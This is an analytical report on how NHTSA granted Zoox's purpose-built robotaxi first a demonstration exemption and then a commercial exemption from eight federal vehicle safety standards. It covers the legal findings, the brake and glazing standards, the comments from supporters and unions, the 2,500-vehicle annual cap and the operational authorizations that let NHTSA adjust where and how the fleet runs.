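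The monthly reports had to cover unplanned shutdowns of the driving system, lost connections of more than 15 seconds, and acceleration or braking above 0.5 g (half the acceleration due to gravity). Zoox also had to list every unplanned instance of a remote assistant guiding the vehicle or confirming its proposed action. This list is useful to a regulator because a robotaxi with a clean crash record can still depend heavily on people in a control room. The public text of the letter does not require anyone to publish the list.

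Condition 14 gave NHTSA the most control over the service. The agency said it would interpret "a change in operation" broadly, to include changes to the vehicle's capabilities, its routes and the conditions in which it ran. Zoox could install new software without asking, as long as the driving system kept at least the same functionality. But it could not use that software to enter a new area or drive in worse weather. NHTSA could also modify, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion.

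NHTSA withheld the appendices that list the vehicles and routes because Zoox had asked for confidentiality, and it blacked out condition 8 entirely. Readers can therefore learn the highest speed limit in each area but not which streets Zoox could use.

Condition 16 reversed Zoox's June 2022 self-certification by requiring the company to cover or remove its statements of compliance. The Reuters story in Carrier Management incorrectly reported that NHTSA had "certified" the vehicles for demonstration use. The agency exempted them because it thought they did not comply.

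The agency closed AQ23001 on the same day. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 64 vehicles, up from one when the case opened. The exemption covered all of them except some from model year 2023, which Zoox had taken off public roads. The summary calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles "rather than seeking an available exemption". It gives Zoox's exemption as the reason for closing the case and mentions no recall or penalty. A company spokesperson said Zoox was glad to "put these discussions behind us", according to The American Bazaar.

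NHTSA never ruled on whether Zoox had broken the law. By the time the dispute ended, Zoox had used the robotaxi on public roads for almost two and a half years under a certification that NHTSA thought was mistaken, and it received federal permission to continue. That outcome does little to deter other companies from relying on a doubtful reading of the standards. However, the demonstration exemption did not let Zoox charge fares, which federal vehicle law would have allowed under certification, so its rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco had to be free.

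### The application for a commercial exemption

To charge for rides, Zoox needed the commercial exemption it had avoided seeking in 2022. The prospects for such an application had improved by mid-2025. In a letter of June 13, 2025, NHTSA (2025) promised to decide most applications "within months rather than years". The agency modelled its new, adjustable operating terms on the demonstration programme.

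Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, 18 days after it received the demonstration exemption. This changed its legal position, at least on paper, because it had certified in 2022 that the robotaxi met every standard and was now asking to be excused from parts of eight. Five of the eight, which cover defogging, wipers, mirrors, brakes and glazing, correspond to problems that the inspectors had reported in 2024. Zoox could still use its old argument about purpose, because it now had to show that the vehicle was as safe overall as one that complied.

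NHTSA handled the application in two stages. On September 25 it published *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), which announced that it had received the application and directed readers to a redacted copy. The agency did not yet invite comments because it wanted to review the application and request anything missing first, so that the public could comment on a fuller file. It had asked for comments on HOLON's bus too early and had to reopen the comment period.

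The questions lasted through the autumn and winter. The documents that NHTSA (2026) lists in the docket include answers from Zoox dated January 15, 2026, and appendices from January 28, among them an owner's manual, an airbag label and an emergency response guide. Public versions of the confidential appendices followed on March 3. NHTSA then took comments from March 11 to April 10, asking in the Federal Register whether to grant the exemption and what terms to attach.

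NHTSA announced its decision on July 30, 2026, a little under 16 weeks after the comment period closed and five days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire. If the decision had come after the exemption expired on August 4, Zoox would have needed an extension, a possibility it had raised in its original request, or had to stop driving its fleet on public roads.

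## The July 2026 decision: how NHTSA found the vehicle safe enough

NHTSA granted Zoox's application because it found the robotaxi at least as safe overall as a car that meets every federal standard. The agency could make that finding without a standard for driving software because the law requires a comparison between vehicles, not a fixed level of safety.

### The two findings the law requires

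Section 30113 of the Safety Act (*General exemptions*) requires NHTSA to find that at least one of four grounds for a commercial exemption applies, in addition to making the public-interest finding. The required safety finding differs greatly from one ground to another.

The hardship ground requires no safety comparison, but the manufacturer must have tried in good faith to comply with the standard. A new safety feature must be at least as safe as the standard requires. An exemption for a low-emission vehicle must not "unreasonably lower" its safety, so some reduction is allowed. Zoox used the fourth ground, which applies only if compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as "nonexempt vehicles".

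Zoox's robotaxi runs on batteries, so the company could probably have applied on the low-emission ground as well, since NHTSA lets applicants name more than one. Zoox instead relied on a test that requires the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as a compliant car. Because the test considers overall safety, a vehicle can do worse than a compliant car in one respect if it does better in another.

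An applicant on this ground must submit "a detailed analysis" of the vehicle's overall safety. In its interim guidance, NHTSA explains that the company should describe how its vehicle differs from one that meets the standard, list any safety features that go beyond federal requirements, and supply test results, including results that show by how much the vehicle falls short. Measuring the shortfall works well for a brake that needs two extra metres to stop a car, but less well for a missing mirror, because a car either has the mirror or does not.

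Companies may add other arguments, such as a description of their engineering processes or an outside assessment. Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

### Why running a taxi counts as selling a car

Zoox obtained the exemption on a ground for manufacturers that the standards prevent from "selling" a vehicle, although Zoox does not plan to sell its robotaxis and the exemption forbids it to sell them to the public.

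NHTSA interprets "sale of the vehicle" to include commercial deployment, so a manufacturer that leases its vehicles or uses them for paid rides can qualify for an exemption. The official summary of the grant refers to "selling, or otherwise commercially deploying" the robotaxi.

This reading makes practical sense. If the equal-safety ground covered only sales, a company that kept its robotaxis could not apply under it, even though the Safety Act's ban applies whether a company sells its vehicles or keeps them.

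NHTSA applies the same reading to the limit on exemptions, where it works against the applicant. The law limits exemptions on this ground to 2,500 vehicles "to be sold" in the United States in any 12 months, and the agency counts vehicles in commercial fleets towards that limit. A company that qualifies for the exemption as a seller therefore can't avoid the limit by saying it only operates its vehicles.

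An opponent could still base a challenge on the wording. Congress listed selling and introducing into commerce separately in the ban, so it evidently knew the difference, but it mentioned only selling in this ground for exemption. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so a judge hearing a challenge would have to decide independently what "selling" means here.

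The word "prevent" raises a similar problem. Zoox could have installed a steering wheel and pedals, as other robotaxi companies do, and charged for rides without an exemption. The standards prevent only the commercial use of this particular design. NHTSA accepts a statement that they do so if the company explains how the vehicle departs from the standards and why it is still as safe. The company does not have to prove that a compliant version would be impossible, unaffordable or less safe. In practice, this ground depends almost entirely on the safety comparison.

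### The eight standards

The exemption excuses Zoox from "certain requirements" in eight standards. The rest of each standard still applies, and some of the standards cover far more than the equipment Zoox left out. The table lists each standard's main requirements, how the vehicle departs from them, and the safety interest that remains when a computer drives. The departures listed for Standards No. 108, 201 and 208 are inferred from the vehicle's design and NHTSA's other plans.

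| Standard | What it requires | Zoox's departure | What still matters without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | A system that clears frost and mist from the windshield | No defogger | Outside sensors need a clear view, but the computer does not look through the windshield |
| No. 104, wiping and washing | Powered wipers with at least two speeds, and a washer | No wipers | The sensors must work in rain and dirt |
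| No. 108, lamps and reflectors | Lamps of set colours, positions and brightness, with certain controls and indicators for the driver | Probably some of the controls or indicators | Other road users still need to see the vehicle and its signals |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors with set fields of view, and a rear camera with a display | No mirrors | The driving system must detect people and vehicles behind it |
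| No. 135, brakes | Stopping distances, performance after failures, and a foot control | No brake pedal | The vehicle must stop as quickly and reliably as before |
| No. 201, interior impact | Surfaces that cushion a blow to the head, and sun visors at the outer front seats | Probably no sun visors | Passengers can still hit the interior in a crash |
| No. 205, glazing | Particular types of glass for particular windows | Windshields not of the required type | Glass can injure passengers or fail to keep them inside |
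| No. 208, crash protection | Seat belts, airbags, limits on crash forces, and warning labels | Probably the position or form of an airbag label | Passengers need belts and airbags as much as ever |

The last column shows why the standards on wipers, defogging and mirrors are the easiest cases for Zoox. They protect people by helping a driver see, but a computer that relies on cameras and other sensors gains nothing from a clean windshield. It needs clean sensors, which none of the three standards tests. Passing or failing them therefore doesn't show whether a vehicle's sensors work well in rain or are blocked by mud.

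Zoox's exemption covers Standards No. 201 and 208, but the company probably needed relief from sun visor and warning label requirements written for cars with a driver's position, not from the rules on how well belts and airbags protect people. Standard No. 201 mainly concerns what happens when a head strikes the inside of a car, but it also requires sun visors. Standard No. 208 covers belts and airbags, and it also requires an airbag warning on the sun visor. Zoox's filings include a document on an airbag label, and when NHTSA announced the exemption, it named sun visors and warning labels among the rules it planned to amend. The agency had already adapted the main crash-protection rules in 2022 for cars without manual controls.

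The windshield glass is harder to dismiss than the missing wipers because it can affect how well passengers are protected in a crash. Standard No. 205 requires a windshield to let a driver see clearly, which includes letting through at least 70% of light, and to behave safely when something hits it. In ordinary cars this means laminated glass, whose plastic layer holds the pieces together when it breaks. If Zoox's windshields fall short only on clarity, passengers lose little more than a view. But if the glass breaks differently, they could be worse off in a crash, and Zoox would have to make up for that with other safety features for the vehicle to be equally safe overall.

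### The brake standard in detail

Standard No. 135 combines rules about results with rules about equipment. Its basic test begins with cold brakes at 100 kilometres per hour (62 miles per hour). The test driver presses the pedal with a force of between 65 and 500 newtons, and the car has to stop within 70 metres. For cars too slow to reach the normal test speed, the limit comes from a formula, in which V is the speed in kilometres per hour and S is the distance in metres:

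S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

The first part allows for the short time the brakes take to build up force. The second covers the braking itself and grows with the square of the speed, because a car going twice as fast has four times as much energy to lose. At 100 kilometres per hour, the first part is 10 metres and the second is 60. Braking to a stop in 60 metres requires an average deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared, or about two-thirds of gravitational acceleration. At 45 miles per hour, the highest posted limit in Zoox's demonstration exemption, the same formula would give a total of about 39 metres.

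The standard also requires the car to be able to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 168 metres if one hydraulic circuit fails. The parking brake must hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes.

An engineer can check all these results without a pedal by telling the vehicle's computer to brake and measuring what happens. NHTSA accepted in 2020 that manufacturers may use tests other than its own. But other parts of the standard are written for a human driver. They limit pedal force so that an ordinary driver is strong enough to stop the car, and they require a lamp that warns the driver of a brake failure and a foot control for the service brakes.

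The strongest reason for the exemption is that a brake pedal would serve no purpose without a driver to press it. Adding one would give Zoox's vehicle the required foot control, but the vehicle would not stop any sooner on an ordinary trip, and a passenger might press the pedal by accident. Leaving it out need not affect whether the vehicle meets the required stopping distances, which it can meet or fail like any other car.

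In its guidance, NHTSA suggests that companies supply the evidence needed to check this: the layout of the braking system, any backups, the hardest braking the driving system can command, and the shortest distance in which it can stop the car from top speed. If the computer can stop the car at least as quickly as a driver pressing a pedal could, and the backups are as good, the missing pedal makes no difference to braking on the road.

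The lack of a steering wheel may matter after a breakdown or a crash. A police officer or firefighter can drive a conventional robotaxi out of the way if the company's system permits it, but nobody can drive Zoox's vehicle from a seat inside. NHTSA suggests that applicants explain whether emergency workers can move their vehicles, and Zoox's filings include a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. Those documents can make the work easier, but a crew probably still needs the company or a tow truck to move a stalled Zoox.

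The brake standard has a more important gap, which applies to every robotaxi. It measures stopping distance from the moment the brake is applied, so it leaves out the distance the car travels before the computer recognises a pedestrian in the road. Good brakes don't help if the computer never recognises the pedestrian, and even a short delay matters. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers nearly 28 metres each second, so a half-second delay uses up 14 metres, a fifth of the permitted stopping distance.

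In June 2026 NHTSA proposed treating vehicles with and without manual controls separately under Standard No. 135, but it was still taking comments when it granted Zoox's exemption.

### Equal to which car?

The law requires a comparison with nonexempt vehicles but does not specify which ones, and the significance of a finding of equal safety depends largely on that choice.

NHTSA could compare Zoox's robotaxi with an otherwise identical hypothetical version that has the missing equipment. It used this method for Nuro's delivery vehicle, with the same driving software in both versions. The hypothetical Zoox would have wipers, mirrors, a pedal and standard glass, most of which would not affect how it drove. The comparison would depend mainly on the glass and on what happens when a vehicle gets stuck.

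This method isolates the effect of the exemption, which is sensible to consider when deciding whether to grant one, but it works equally well for a vehicle that drives badly. If a robotaxi ran one red light in every hundred, mirrors would not stop it from doing so, and the versions with and without mirrors would be equally dangerous.

NHTSA could instead compare the robotaxi with a human-driven car. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Zoox's petition promised a level of safety at least equal to that of human-driven vehicles. Passengers and pedestrians presumably care most about this comparison, but it requires evidence about driving, such as crash rates over many miles, which a fleet of 105 vehicles produces slowly.

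A conventional robotaxi is also a nonexempt vehicle. Comparing Zoox with one would show whether passengers lose anything when a company removes the controls, but it would raise the problem of which competitor to choose. A conventional car complies with federal law even if its driving software is poor, so it would be easy to choose a competitor that sets a low standard.

NHTSA's guidance fits the narrow comparison best. A company must explain how its vehicle differs from one that conforms to the standards. NHTSA only "suggests" providing information about the driving system, mainly to help the agency judge the public interest and set operating terms. Companies may also use it to argue that their vehicles are as safe as conforming ones, but they don't have to.

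NHTSA had said in its Nuro decision that the driving system's competence might matter if a company sought relief from many more requirements than Nuro did. That gave the agency reason to look further in Zoox's case, and its questions to Zoox covered the driving system.

NHTSA's experts could review Zoox's software and find its tests persuasive, but they had no federal standard to hold it to. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, described its approach as "strong enforcement oversight while we create performance requirements" (quoted in Alvarez, 2026, *Zoox is cleared to charge for the robotaxi rides*).

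Baker Donelson quotes NHTSA's finding that the vehicle "would provide an equivalent level of safety" and sees the decision as a shift from design rules towards "demonstrated performance". That is a fair description of how NHTSA treats the missing equipment, since Zoox no longer needs a pedal if it can show that the vehicle is as safe without one. But it is too generous about how the agency regulates driving, because a company can hardly demonstrate that its software meets a required level of performance when nobody has set one.

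The finding supports the fairly modest conclusion that Zoox's unusual design does not make the robotaxi less safe overall than a car with the usual equipment. It is much weaker evidence that the robotaxi avoids cyclists better than a human driver does. It also does not cover how the next version of the software will drive, which is one reason NHTSA attached operating terms it can revise.

Outsiders have trouble checking even the modest conclusion, because the public docket contains only redacted versions of Zoox's application and answers. Section 30113 lets the agency publish information from an application unless it concerns a trade secret or "other confidential information not relevant to the application". On one reading, NHTSA could publish confidential material that bears directly on safety, since that material is relevant, but the law does not require it to. The agency must publish its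 reasons for granting an exemption, and its notice on Zoox is 14 pages long.

### The public interest

Section 30113 does not define the public interest, and NHTSA interprets the phrase broadly. In its guidance, the agency mentions safety, innovation, the environment, accessibility, effects on labour and the efficiency of transport, and invites companies to submit letters of support, surveys or other evidence of how communities have responded. Applicants can therefore cite benefits, and opponents can cite harms such as lost jobs, that would not count in a comparison of two vehicles' safety.

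The public-interest finding also gives NHTSA its clearest opportunity to consider how a robotaxi drives. The information it suggests for this purpose includes:

- the roads, speeds and weather in which the system can operate, and how the company keeps it within those limits;
- how far the system has already driven, with any deaths or injuries and any property damage on public roads in the previous five years;
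- the measures and thresholds by which the company decides that the system is safe enough;
- how the vehicle behaves after a crash or a failure, and how it responds to police, roadworks and emergency crews;
- the training of remote staff and the number of vehicles for each of them.

This would cover most of what a cautious regulator would want to know about the driving. But the company chooses its own safety thresholds, and NHTSA decides case by case whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. The red-light robotaxi from the earlier example could pass the narrow equipment comparison, but NHTSA could still refuse it an exemption as contrary to the public interest.

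Under its guidance, NHTSA may impose conditions to ensure that an exemption serves the public interest or that the vehicle meets the ground on which the company applied. A vehicle that would be too risky in heavy rain might be acceptable if it has to stay parked then. Zoox's exemption comes with limits of this kind, so its safety case depends partly on where and when the vehicles run. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertain technology, but it complicates the phrase "as safe as a compliant car," because the owner of a compliant car can drive it in a storm.

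### What supporters told NHTSA

Zoox's supporters included a think tank, business groups and vehicle suppliers.

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, supported the application and argued for performance-based standards. Its basic argument is strong, because a rule that requires a stopping distance rather than a pedal lets engineers find a better way to stop a car. Congress created exemptions so that old rules would not keep equally safe designs off the road, and the pedal requirement Zoox faced is a nearly perfect example of such a rule.

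R Street's argument for replacing equipment rules with performance rules depends on the performance rules existing. They exist for brakes, so NHTSA can waive the foot control and still require the vehicle to stop within 70 metres. There is no equivalent measure for recognising a child behind a parked van. The argument therefore supports the exemption from the pedal requirement better than it supports confidence in the vehicle as a whole.

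MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, also objected to standards that assume a human driver and called for technology-neutral rules. Its comment described the exemption ground for new safety features, but Zoox had applied on the ground of overall safety. On the safety-feature ground, Zoox would have had to identify a feature, document the research behind it and show that it was at least as safe as the standard. If that feature had been the driving system, the application would have been mainly about the software.

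The US Chamber of Commerce focused on the public interest. In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw gave estimates of the effect of autonomous vehicles on crashes and deaths and argued that the vehicles would make transport more accessible. The comment cited the Chamber's own 2023 report on the vehicles' social and economic benefits and an article comparing progress in the United States, China and Europe. The Consumer Technology Association's *Zoox* (2026) also urged approval so that Zoox could deploy its vehicle commercially.

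If robotaxis turn out to be much safer than human drivers, delay will lead to deaths that regulators can easily overlook because nobody can identify the victims. People who can't drive because of a disability may also benefit greatly from a car that needs no driver. These are serious public-interest arguments, and a regulator would be wrong to consider only the risks of approval.

Most of these benefits, however, come from the automated driving, not the missing pedals. A conventional robotaxi can also carry a blind passenger or avoid the mistakes a drunk driver would make. To justify this particular exemption, supporters need to show either that the purpose-built design adds something, such as a better cabin or cheaper vehicles, or that the exemption would put more good robotaxis on the road. National estimates also assume many more vehicles than the few thousand Zoox may build. They can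 show why automated driving is worth pursuing, but not whether Zoox's version is safe.

NHTSA granted the exemption, as supporters wanted, and in doing so necessarily found that Zoox's proposal served the public interest. But it did not accept that outdated equipment rules were reason enough to let the vehicles run without special supervision.

### What the unions objected to

The Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of transport unions within the AFL-CIO union federation, asked NHTSA to reject the application or impose strict conditions. In *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), it raised concerns about precedent, cybersecurity and the lack of proof that the vehicle was equally safe. The coalition also endorsed comments from unions representing transit, rail and service workers.

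The unions have an interest in protecting driving jobs and the Chamber has an interest in new business, but neither interest makes their arguments wrong. NHTSA's guidance lists effects on labour among the interests that an application may address, so they are a legitimate part of the decision. They belong in the public-interest finding because a threat to taxi drivers' jobs is not evidence about how well a robotaxi brakes.

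One concern is that other companies could use the finding of equal safety for Zoox's vehicle as a precedent. A second company with a similar vehicle could argue that NHTSA should accept the same missing pedal and mirrors, even if the company's software had much less experience on the road. The law gives some protection, because each manufacturer needs its own application, public comment period and findings. But the policy is partly meant to set precedents, since NHTSA wants faster exemptions, and companies will copy an application that worked. The protection will depend on whether NHTSA examines the next company's driving as closely as its list of missing parts.

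The cybersecurity objection is stronger for a vehicle without controls. Someone who broke into a fleet's computers might affect many vehicles at once, and passengers would have no steering wheel or pedals to respond with. But no federal safety standard sets a cybersecurity requirement for passenger cars, so a robotaxi that meets every standard could have the same weakness. Its passengers usually sit in the back, where they can't easily reach the pedals in an emergency. The missing controls therefore add less risk than they first appear to, although their absence removes one possible way to stop the car.

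NHTSA requires Zoox to be able to order all its vehicles to stop operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk, as Baker Donelson notes. This would help in a cyberattack if Zoox noticed the attack and still controlled its own systems. It would be less useful if the intruder had blocked the command, and attackers would have reason to target the command itself.

The lack of proof is the most serious of the three objections. Section 30113 requires the manufacturer to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as nonexempt vehicles. A sceptic can reasonably argue that overall safety includes how the vehicle drives, because good brakes don't protect a person the car fails to detect in time. On this view, comparing a robotaxi with an identical one that has mirrors avoids the main issue.

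The best response is that the legal test is whether an exemption makes things worse, and keeping the pedal requirement for Zoox would not improve any company's software. Refusing Zoox because it hasn't passed a federal driving test would hold it to a rule that companies with conventional robotaxis don't face. That is a persuasive argument for treating the companies equally, but it does little to answer someone who thinks they all need a driving test.

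NHTSA rejected the unions' request that it refuse the exemption, but it imposed conditions, including regular reports on how the vehicles perform. Baker Donelson says the agency's stated purpose for the reports was to gather data for a national standard on automated driving. NHTSA will therefore use paid rides to collect some of the evidence that a sceptic would have wanted before they began. It could hardly have collected all of it beforehand, because it takes a great deal of driving to produce evidence about rare crashes.

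## The terms of the exemption: 2,500 vehicles a year and continuing oversight

NHTSA's finding of equal safety mainly concerned the vehicle's equipment, so the agency relied on the terms of the exemption to supervise the driving. Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that the robotaxi's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant car, but that NHTSA still wanted to "make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately", as Carrier Management reported. The terms limit how many robotaxis Zoox can build and for how long, and let NHTSA control where and how each one runs for its whole working life.

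### How the cap works

Congress set the limit of 2,500 vehicles, and NHTSA cannot raise it. Under section 30113(d) of the Safety Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30113*, the agency can grant an exemption on the overall-safety ground only if the exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. The same limit applies to exemptions for new safety features and low-emission vehicles. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would raise the limit.

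The hardship ground has no such limit, but only manufacturers that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in their most recent year of production can use it. Zoox by itself is small enough, but it would have had to submit three years of financial statements and show that complying with the standards would cause it substantial economic hardship. That would be difficult to show because Amazon owns the company.

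The cap limits how many vehicles Zoox adds each year, not how many it has on the road at once. If Zoox scraps a robotaxi after a crash, both that vehicle and its replacement presumably count toward the cap. Test vehicles under a separate demonstration exemption probably don't count, because NHTSA applies the limit to vehicles made for sale or commercial use.

The exemption lasts two years, and Zoox can add at most 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period. That allows 5,000 in total, the figure in the headline of Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Unused places do not carry over, so if Zoox adds only 500 vehicles in the first year, it can reach at most 3,000 by July 2028.

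The word "any" in the statute may matter if production grows quickly. Suppose Zoox built 2,500 robotaxis between May and July 2027, at the end of the exemption's first year. If the limit applies separately to each year of the exemption, Zoox could build another 2,500 that August. But if "any 12-month period" means any 12 months in a row, Zoox would have to wait until the following May, because otherwise it would have built 5,000 vehicles within 12 months. Zoox applied for 2,500 in "each 12-month period covered by the exemption", which fits the first reading better. The total for the two years is 5,000 either way.

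Zoox is far below the limit. It had 105 robotaxis in July 2026, about 40 more than NHTSA listed when it closed its investigation in August 2025. To build 2,500 in a year, Zoox would have to produce about 48 a week, which would equal its entire July fleet roughly every 15 days.

Zoox opened its factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025. Just Auto gives its size as 220,000 square feet. The company has said that the factory could assemble more than 10,000 robotaxis a year at full scale, well above the exemption's cap of 2,500. The cap is unlikely to slow Zoox down at first, but it limits the business Amazon can plan, because Zoox has little reason to run the factory at full scale if it can deploy only a quarter of the output in the United States.

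### Production, renewal and termination

Zoox cannot build vehicles under the exemption after July 31, 2028, unless NHTSA extends it. A robotaxi built that month could still be carrying passengers in the 2030s, and the exemption's terms would still apply to it.

If NHTSA finishes changing the standards that the robotaxi fails, Zoox could certify new vehicles as compliant and run them without the exemption's conditions. Older vehicles of the same design would remain subject to those conditions, even if they used the same software on the same streets. NHTSA would probably relax the older vehicles' terms, but that would require a decision by the agency.

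To renew the exemption, Zoox would have to go through the whole process again, including public notice and comment. It would also have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it had deployed under the existing exemption. NHTSA suggests that companies with automated vehicles also describe any hardware or software changes since the last grant.

If Zoox files a valid renewal application by June 1, 2028, 60 days before the exemption ends on July 31, the exemption stays in force until NHTSA decides. NHTSA took about eleven months to decide on Zoox's first application. If it took as long on a renewal application filed at the deadline, the exemption would last until about May 2029. Zoox could presumably keep building up to 2,500 vehicles a year during the review, so the total of 5,000 is a limit only for the first two years.

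The rule also makes it easier for NHTSA to delay a decision. If the agency did not want to refuse a renewal or defend granting one, it could leave the application pending while production continued. But if Zoox missed the deadline and the exemption lapsed, the company would have to stop production, although it could keep running its existing vehicles.

NHTSA can terminate or modify the exemption early if it is no longer consistent with the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, or if Zoox obtained it with false, fraudulent or misleading information. Anyone with an interest can petition for termination, so the transport unions that opposed Zoox's application could do so if the vehicles performed badly. NHTSA has to publish notice of such petitions and its action on them.

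Morrison told Reuters that the agency could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues". The public-interest ground is broad enough to allow this, since an exemption that endangers people is hard to reconcile with a law meant to reduce traffic deaths. But terminating an exemption is a drastic response to a problem that may affect only one city or one kind of weather. The new oversight system gives NHTSA more limited measures.

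### Operational authorizations

NHTSA seldom attached conditions to commercial exemptions in the past. It announced adjustable terms for automated vehicles in the letter of June 13, 2025, and began using the new approach immediately. Zoox applied ten weeks later, so NHTSA handled its whole application under that approach.

Oversight starts with the published grant, which includes a permanent term that makes the vehicles subject to continuing supervision. The term itself does not need to name cities or speed limits. The official summary of Zoox's grant calls it an "enhanced oversight condition".

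NHTSA puts the details in an operational authorization, the first of which it issues with the grant. The company can begin commercial service under federal vehicle law immediately, within the authorization's limits. Before granting an exemption, NHTSA discusses the proposed conditions with the applicant. The agency says it aims to put safety first without unduly burdening the company.

When the company wants to expand, it asks for a modified authorization, which might cover a new city, a new capability such as driving in heavier rain, or the removal of a condition that has become unnecessary. NHTSA can also change the terms if a safety problem arises. It publishes each authorization in the exemption's docket.

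| Part of the permission | What it settles | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The exemption | Which requirements the vehicles need not meet, how many Zoox may add and when it may build them | Renewal requires a new application and public comment. NHTSA may terminate or modify the exemption on two grounds. |
| The permanent oversight term | That the vehicles remain under NHTSA's operational supervision for life | It is part of the grant, so the rules for modifying an exemption apply. |
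| The operational authorization | Where, when and how the vehicles may run, and what Zoox must report | NHTSA may change it by public letter, without a new exemption or comment period. |

The cap allows Zoox to build up to 2,500 robotaxis a year, but its authorization limits where it can use them. If the authorization covers too few streets, Zoox may have nowhere to use most of those vehicles. A broader authorization would not raise the cap.

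NHTSA has had a lot of practice writing and revising conditions for the demonstration exemptions on which it modelled the system. But the average project with imported vehicles had only one or two, so this experience is less relevant to supervising a commercial fleet that may grow to thousands.

### What the first authorization requires

Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, according to Baker Donelson. This partly addresses the unions' concern that passengers could be stuck in a disabled car without controls, although an assistant can help only while the vehicle has a working connection.

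All remote operators must be in the United States. NHTSA can inspect a domestic control room more easily, and signals travel a shorter distance than they would from another continent. The rule also stops Zoox from moving the work to countries with lower wages, which may please the unions but has little to do with how well a robotaxi drives. Baker Donelson does not mention a minimum number of remote operators per vehicle. That ratio could matter a great deal as the fleet grows, because one power cut or flooded junction can leave many robotaxis needing help at once.

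The exemption bars the vehicles from operating in adverse weather, much as the demonstration exemption did. This limits the company little in Las Vegas, which is usually dry, but more in San Francisco, where fog is common. People also tend to want taxis most when it rains, so Zoox has a commercial reason to seek a wider authorization. NHTSA can ask for evidence that the sensors work in rain before granting one.

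Children under eight may not ride unaccompanied. The demonstration exemption had barred them altogether. If Baker Donelson's summary is exact, a parent can now bring a small child, which makes the robotaxi much more useful to families. But infants and small children need suitable child seats, and the parent presumably has to fit them, since there is no driver to help.

Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, so the agency can ask questions or look for changes in the monthly figures. This is much weaker oversight than approving the software. NHTSA would struggle to approve each release because it has no standard for testing the driving. It can more easily judge whether a vehicle should enter a new area than whether a new version of its code is safe.

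Each month Zoox must report lane departures, citations for moving violations, and disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving. Disengagements can warn of problems, but they are a poor measure of safety because a cautious system may hand over control or stop often without coming close to a crash, while a worse one may keep driving into danger. NHTSA can learn more by following the same fleet over time, as long as it allows for changes in the roads and weather.

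Crashes and other incidents have their own reporting deadlines. Zoox must supply crash data, video and police reports, and Carrier Management reports that NHTSA also wants to know about inappropriate stops on roads. A separate NHTSA order from 2021 already requires every company with automated vehicles to report certain crashes, even if the vehicles have steering wheels. The exemption therefore adds most to the agency's knowledge of incidents other than crashes, such as a robotaxi blocking a lane.

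Zoox also has to publish maps of where its vehicles operate. In 2025, NHTSA kept the approved routes secret at the company's request. Residents and city officials can now check whether the robotaxis are allowed on a street, though the maps are less useful for judging how well the vehicles drive there.

The power to stop the whole fleet, which Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch" requirement, is well suited to software faults, because every vehicle may have the same fault. But a robotaxi that stops in traffic creates a hazard, so a good shutdown would let each vehicle stop somewhere safe and let its passengers out first. This becomes harder as the fleet grows.

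NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. It could, for example, keep the vehicles out of one district until Zoox corrected a problem, without having to show that the whole exemption was against the public interest. It could also suspend all operations while leaving the exemption in place.

The unions had asked NHTSA to refuse the exemption, but the Transportation Trades Department also listed the conditions it wanted if the agency said yes, several of which resemble the final terms. The coalition wanted NHTSA to approve any change in the vehicle's operating conditions in advance, and the authorization system requires Zoox to get permission before it expands. The coalition also wanted data on malfunctions and remote interventions, which the monthly reports cover at least in part. It requested reports on the company's safety workforce and a ban on marketing the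 vehicles to public transport agencies as well, but neither is among the main conditions that Baker Donelson describes.

NHTSA appears to have issued Zoox only one authorization so far. A second would be the first real test of the system, because NHTSA would have to decide how much evidence from the existing service is enough to justify expanding it.

### Robotaxis built before the exemption

On July 31, 2026, NHTSA published an interim final rule that opened commercial exemptions to existing vehicles by letting the agency's administrator decide which vehicles an exemption covers. An interim final rule has legal force before the agency has considered public comments on it. The rule also ended a requirement to submit applications in three copies and allowed electronic filing.

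The rule exempts older vehicles only if NHTSA includes them when it grants an exemption. Under NHTSA's guidance, exemptions generally cover vehicles made from the effective date. The timing leaves little doubt that the agency meant the change to cover Zoox's existing fleet. It changed the rule on the day Zoox's exemption began, four days before the fleet's demonstration exemption was due to end, and no other company then had a new commercial exemption to which the change could apply.

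There is a good practical argument for the change. A robotaxi that Zoox built on July 30 is no more dangerous than an identical one built on August 1, so scrapping it to build a replacement would be wasteful. Existing vehicles also have a record on public roads, so NHTSA knows more about them than about vehicles not yet built.

The argument against the new rule is that it weakens the incentive to get permission before building a noncompliant fleet. Under the old rule, building first was risky because a later exemption would not cover those vehicles. Now a company can build first and hope that NHTSA includes the vehicles afterwards, though it still needs a demonstration exemption or some other lawful basis to use them on public roads in the meantime. Zoox had already spent more than two years driving under a certification that NHTSA rejected, and now its existing vehicles could earn fares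 as well.

NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for public comments on the rule from August 31 to September 30 after the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked for more time. By the new deadline, the exemption had been in force for two months. The comments came too late to influence NHTSA's decision on Zoox, but they may affect how it treats the next applicant.

### Should NHTSA be able to change the terms by letter?

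The best argument for adjustable terms is that a robotaxi's abilities can change without any change to its body. A software update may let it handle a type of junction it used to avoid, or may introduce a fault that went undetected in testing. If the terms were fixed, strict conditions would keep a much better system on the same few streets years later, while loose ones would let an immature system expand before it was ready.

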